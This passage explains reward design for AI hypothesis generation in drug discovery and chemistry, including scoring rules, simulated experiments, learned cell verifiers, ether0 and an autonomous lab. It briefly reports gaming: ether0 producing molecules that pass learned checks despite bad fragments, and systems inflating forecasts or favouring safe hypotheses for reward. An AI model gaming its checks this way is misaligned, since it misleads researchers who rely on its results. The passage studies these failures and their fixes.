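
Rewarding a success requires the same care, because a drug may work for a reason other than the proposed mechanism, as with KIRA6. The proposed mechanism should receive no reward until an experiment has tested it.

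### Rewards that don't favour safe hypotheses

If confirmation is all that counts, the best strategy is to propose things that everybody already expects. A proper scoring rule helps to avoid this. The system states a probability $p$ that the hypothesis will hold, and the rule gives it the highest expected reward for stating its honest estimate. To stop it from collecting easy points, the laboratory subtracts the score of a reference forecast $p_0$, which experts could make without seeing the system's argument:

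$$R=\begin{cases}\log_2\dfrac{p}{p_0}&\text{if the hypothesis holds}\\[2ex]\log_2\dfrac{1-p}{1-p_0}&\text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

If the true probability is $q$, the part of the expected reward that depends on $p$ is $q\log_2p+(1-q)\log_2(1-p)$. As with the Bradley-Terry fit, this is largest when $p=q$. The reference forecast doesn't change the best answer because the system has no control over it.

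The table applies the rule to three hypotheses about the new lung disease. The last two columns assume that the system's probability is correct.

| Hypothesis | Reference | System | Reward if it holds | Reward if it fails | Expected reward | Expected reward for confirmation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of a drug that already works | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| A, the familiar antiviral | 60% | 10% | −2.58 | +1.17 | +0.79 | 0.10 |
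| B, the heartburn tablet | 5% | 30% | +2.58 | −0.44 | +0.47 | 0.30 |

Under the confirmation reward, the near-copy gets by far the highest reward. Under the scoring rule, it gets nothing, and the system gains most by predicting that the antiviral will probably fail. This encourages it to propose null hypotheses, which current models rarely do. The scoring rule also penalizes exaggerated probabilities. If the system gives the heartburn tablet a 30% chance when the true chance is 5%, it loses 0.29 on average.

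The rule can easily account for assay errors if the system forecasts the assay's result instead of whether the drug works. With the assay above, a 30% chance that a drug works means a 27.5% chance of a positive result, and the rule scores the 27.5% forecast against the laboratory result.

The rule gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of zero that turns out wrong, so the laboratory should restrict forecasts to a range such as 1% to 99%. It also rewards a trivial surprise as much as an important one. People can weight the reward by importance, as long as they fix the weight before the system makes its forecast. If only drugs with high forecasts get tested, the system can inflate a forecast to get a test. The randomly drawn places in each batch also help with this problem.

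Information gain would also stop the system from favouring safe hypotheses, but it is better suited to choosing tests than to rewarding forecasts. It depends only on how uncertain the outcome was, so a system can't earn a higher reward by being right. For example, an error-free experiment yields 0.47 bits if the chance of success is either 90% or 10%, and 1 bit if it is 50%.

### Simulated experiments

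With so few real results, researchers have tried to develop feedback methods on simulated ones. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MOOSE-Chem3*, built a simulator for chemistry that needs to know the correct hypothesis in advance. A language model splits that hypothesis into components and gives each a weight $w_i$. It then rates from 0 to 1 how closely the matching part of a candidate works in the same way ($s_i$). The simulated result is

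$$S=\Big(\prod_{i\in\mathcal C}\mathbf 1[s_i>0]\Big)\sum_i w_i s_i$$

Here $\mathcal C$ is the set of components essential to the reaction. A candidate with similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 1 on components weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 scores 0.75. If it lacked any essential component, it would score zero.

Liu and colleagues compared the simulator with published results for 124 hypotheses in 30 groups. The average rank correlation was 0.96, and the simulator ordered the hypotheses correctly in 26 groups. However, each group had only three to six hypotheses. In a group of four that includes the correct hypothesis, the simulator automatically places it first, so ordering the other three at random would already give an average correlation of 0.6.

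The team then used simulated results to guide a search. For each of 51 chemistry problems, the system had to find the published hypothesis among 64 candidates, testing one at a time.

| Method | Average tests needed |
|---|---|
| Random order | 32.0 |
| Ranking by the model, without results | 33.3 |
| Results, with grouping and analysis | 15.2 |
| Results and analysis, without grouping | 28.0 |
| Results only | 35.6 |

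The method that needed 15.2 tests groups hypotheses by what their components do, so that one result gives information about the whole group. Simply giving the model its past results worked no better than testing hypotheses in random order. Pasting results into a prompt may therefore not help, although the model tested was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and old.

The saving depends on getting each result before choosing the next test. At six weeks per result, 15.2 tests in a row would take 91 weeks. A laboratory that ran five tests at a time in random order would need about seven batches, or 42 weeks. To beat 42 weeks, the method would have to choose tests in whole batches, and it would then learn less from each result.

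The search used simulated results instead of laboratory experiments. The simulator gives better results to candidates more similar to the published hypothesis, so it can't reward a different idea that works equally well. GPT-4o-mini ran both the simulator and the search, which may make the simulated results easier for the search to interpret than real ones. When Liu and colleagues distorted the feedback with many false peaks and valleys, the method needed 32.7 tests and lost its advantage over testing in random order.

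### Learned cell models

A verifier is anything that grades a model's answers during training. In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues replaced experiments with a soft verifier, which returns a probability instead of a yes or no. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on questions such as whether turning down one gene in a liver cancer cell line changes the activity of another. The reward came from experimental data in one version and from a small neural network that predicts such effects in another.

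The models were tested on PerturbQA, a benchmark with data from four human cell lines. SUMMER is an earlier method that combines a language model with experimental data and knowledge about genes.

| Model | F1 | Real effects found | Non-effects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained for the task | 0.23 | 53% | 52% |
| SUMMER | 0.70 | 63% | 97% |
| Trained with the neural network's rewards | 0.67 | 81% | 90% |
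| Trained with experimental rewards | 0.75 | 83% | 94% |

The soft verifier produced most of the improvement. But if 10% of candidate effects are real, "yes" answers from the model trained on the soft verifier would be right about 48% of the time, compared with 60% for the model trained on experiments.

With a fifth of the data, the two kinds of reward gave similar F1 scores, 0.59 and 0.58, and a mixture reached 0.65. The two sources covered different questions, so some of the mixture's gain may come from training on more questions. When Istrate and colleagues added rewards based on a database of known gene functions, starting with the database and finishing with experiments worked better than the reverse. A laboratory with few results could likewise start with a database and save its own data for the last stage of training.

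The verifier still needs experiments, because the neural network learned from them. In the strictest test, the network learned from three cell lines and supplied rewards for the fourth, so it still relied on measurements of the same kind of effect in similar cells. *VCWorld* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) notes that data quality, data coverage and differences between experimental batches limit how well such cell models generalise.

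The laboratory with 30 drugs would need a model to generalize further, from switching genes down to adding drugs. *PertReason* (2026) introduces a benchmark that includes this step and reports that it exposes failures existing benchmarks often miss. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training on worked examples made models worse outside their own domain, while reinforcement learning recovered some of that loss if the starting model already handled biological language well. *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for biology as still in its early stages.

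Biohub's *Reasoning with cells*, the developers' own account of rBio, acknowledges that soft rewards could produce an inaccurate model. To check, the team compared rBio with untrained language models, and rBio did better. The comparison shows that rBio learned something useful, but not whether it also learned the verifier's mistakes. To find out, the team would have to look at the questions on which the verifier and the experiments disagree.

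### Chemistry with checkable answers

Chemistry has many questions whose answers a computer can check, and ether0 was trained mostly on those. The counts below add up to 631,879, slightly less than the total Narayanan and colleagues give.

| How training checks the answer | Example | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| A program | Propose a molecule with a given formula | 432,801 |
| A trained prediction model, with other checks | Change a molecule so that it dissolves better | 183,229 |
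| Multiple choice, with a measured answer | Pick the molecule that crosses the blood-brain barrier | 15,849 |

ether0 did well on tasks that have a clear answer. After training on 46,000 examples, it predicted the product of a reaction correctly 70% of the time, compared with 64% for a specialised model trained on nearly 480,000 reactions.

No accurate checker exists for the properties that matter most for a drug, such as toxicity and receptor binding, so they appear only in the multiple-choice questions. These questions make up about 2.5% of the training problems. On them, ether0 scored 50.1% and OpenAI's o1 scored 52.2%, but ether0 scored higher than all the general models in the comparison when the prompt included one solved example.

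When ether0 redesigns a molecule to dissolve better, another model estimates the new solubility, but nobody measures it. Training also produced molecules that passed the checks despite containing undesirable fragments, a mild case of gaming a learned score. The team removed such answers from one stage of the training data, then added a reward for molecule quality to discourage the model from producing these fragments again. None of the checks tests a hypothesis about a disease, so a molecule that passes them all may still do nothing for a patient.

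### Automated laboratories

An automated laboratory still runs the experiment but shortens the wait for results. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply, using a mixture of cell contents instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes, a program rejected any that the robots couldn't carry out, and GPT-5 then received the measured yields as data files.

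The robots filled 480 plates in six rounds over six months. The preprint gives a total of 29,527 different recipes, although its figures for the six rounds add up to 28,008. OpenAI reports more than 36,000. By any of these counts, the system produced over a thousand times as many results as the laboratory in the running example would in the same time.

Reducing measurement noise also helped. At first, repeated measurements of the same recipe varied by more than 40%. People changed the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%. At 40% variation, each recipe would have needed about 22 repeats to match the precision of four repeats at 17%.

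The best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published one, and produced 27% more protein per litre. The published figures come from another laboratory's report, so differences in equipment and materials may account for part of the gap.

GPT-5's share of the credit is also hard to determine. After the third round, people switched to a different DNA template and improved the preparation of the cell extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the best published recipe. Performance then jumped. The higher yield alone would have cut the cost from $698 to about $550, more than half of the total saving, and the new template and extract probably contributed to that yield. Running the old recipes with them would have shown how much.

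The robots' measurements were an interim score, because the final comparison used small tubes that people filled by hand. Among the six best recipes, the one with the highest yield on the robots' plates (0.78 grams per litre) made 2.77 grams per litre in tubes, less than the 3.04 from the recipe with the lowest plate yield (0.29). The ranking changed between plates and tubes, but six recipes picked for their good results can't show how well plates predict tubes in general.

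The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the project's limitations significant. The team optimised production of one protein that is easy to measure because it glows, in reactions that take about 20 hours. Similar machines could run a virus assay in human cells more than once a week if each round takes 72 hours, but robots can't speed up a trial that has to follow patients for months.
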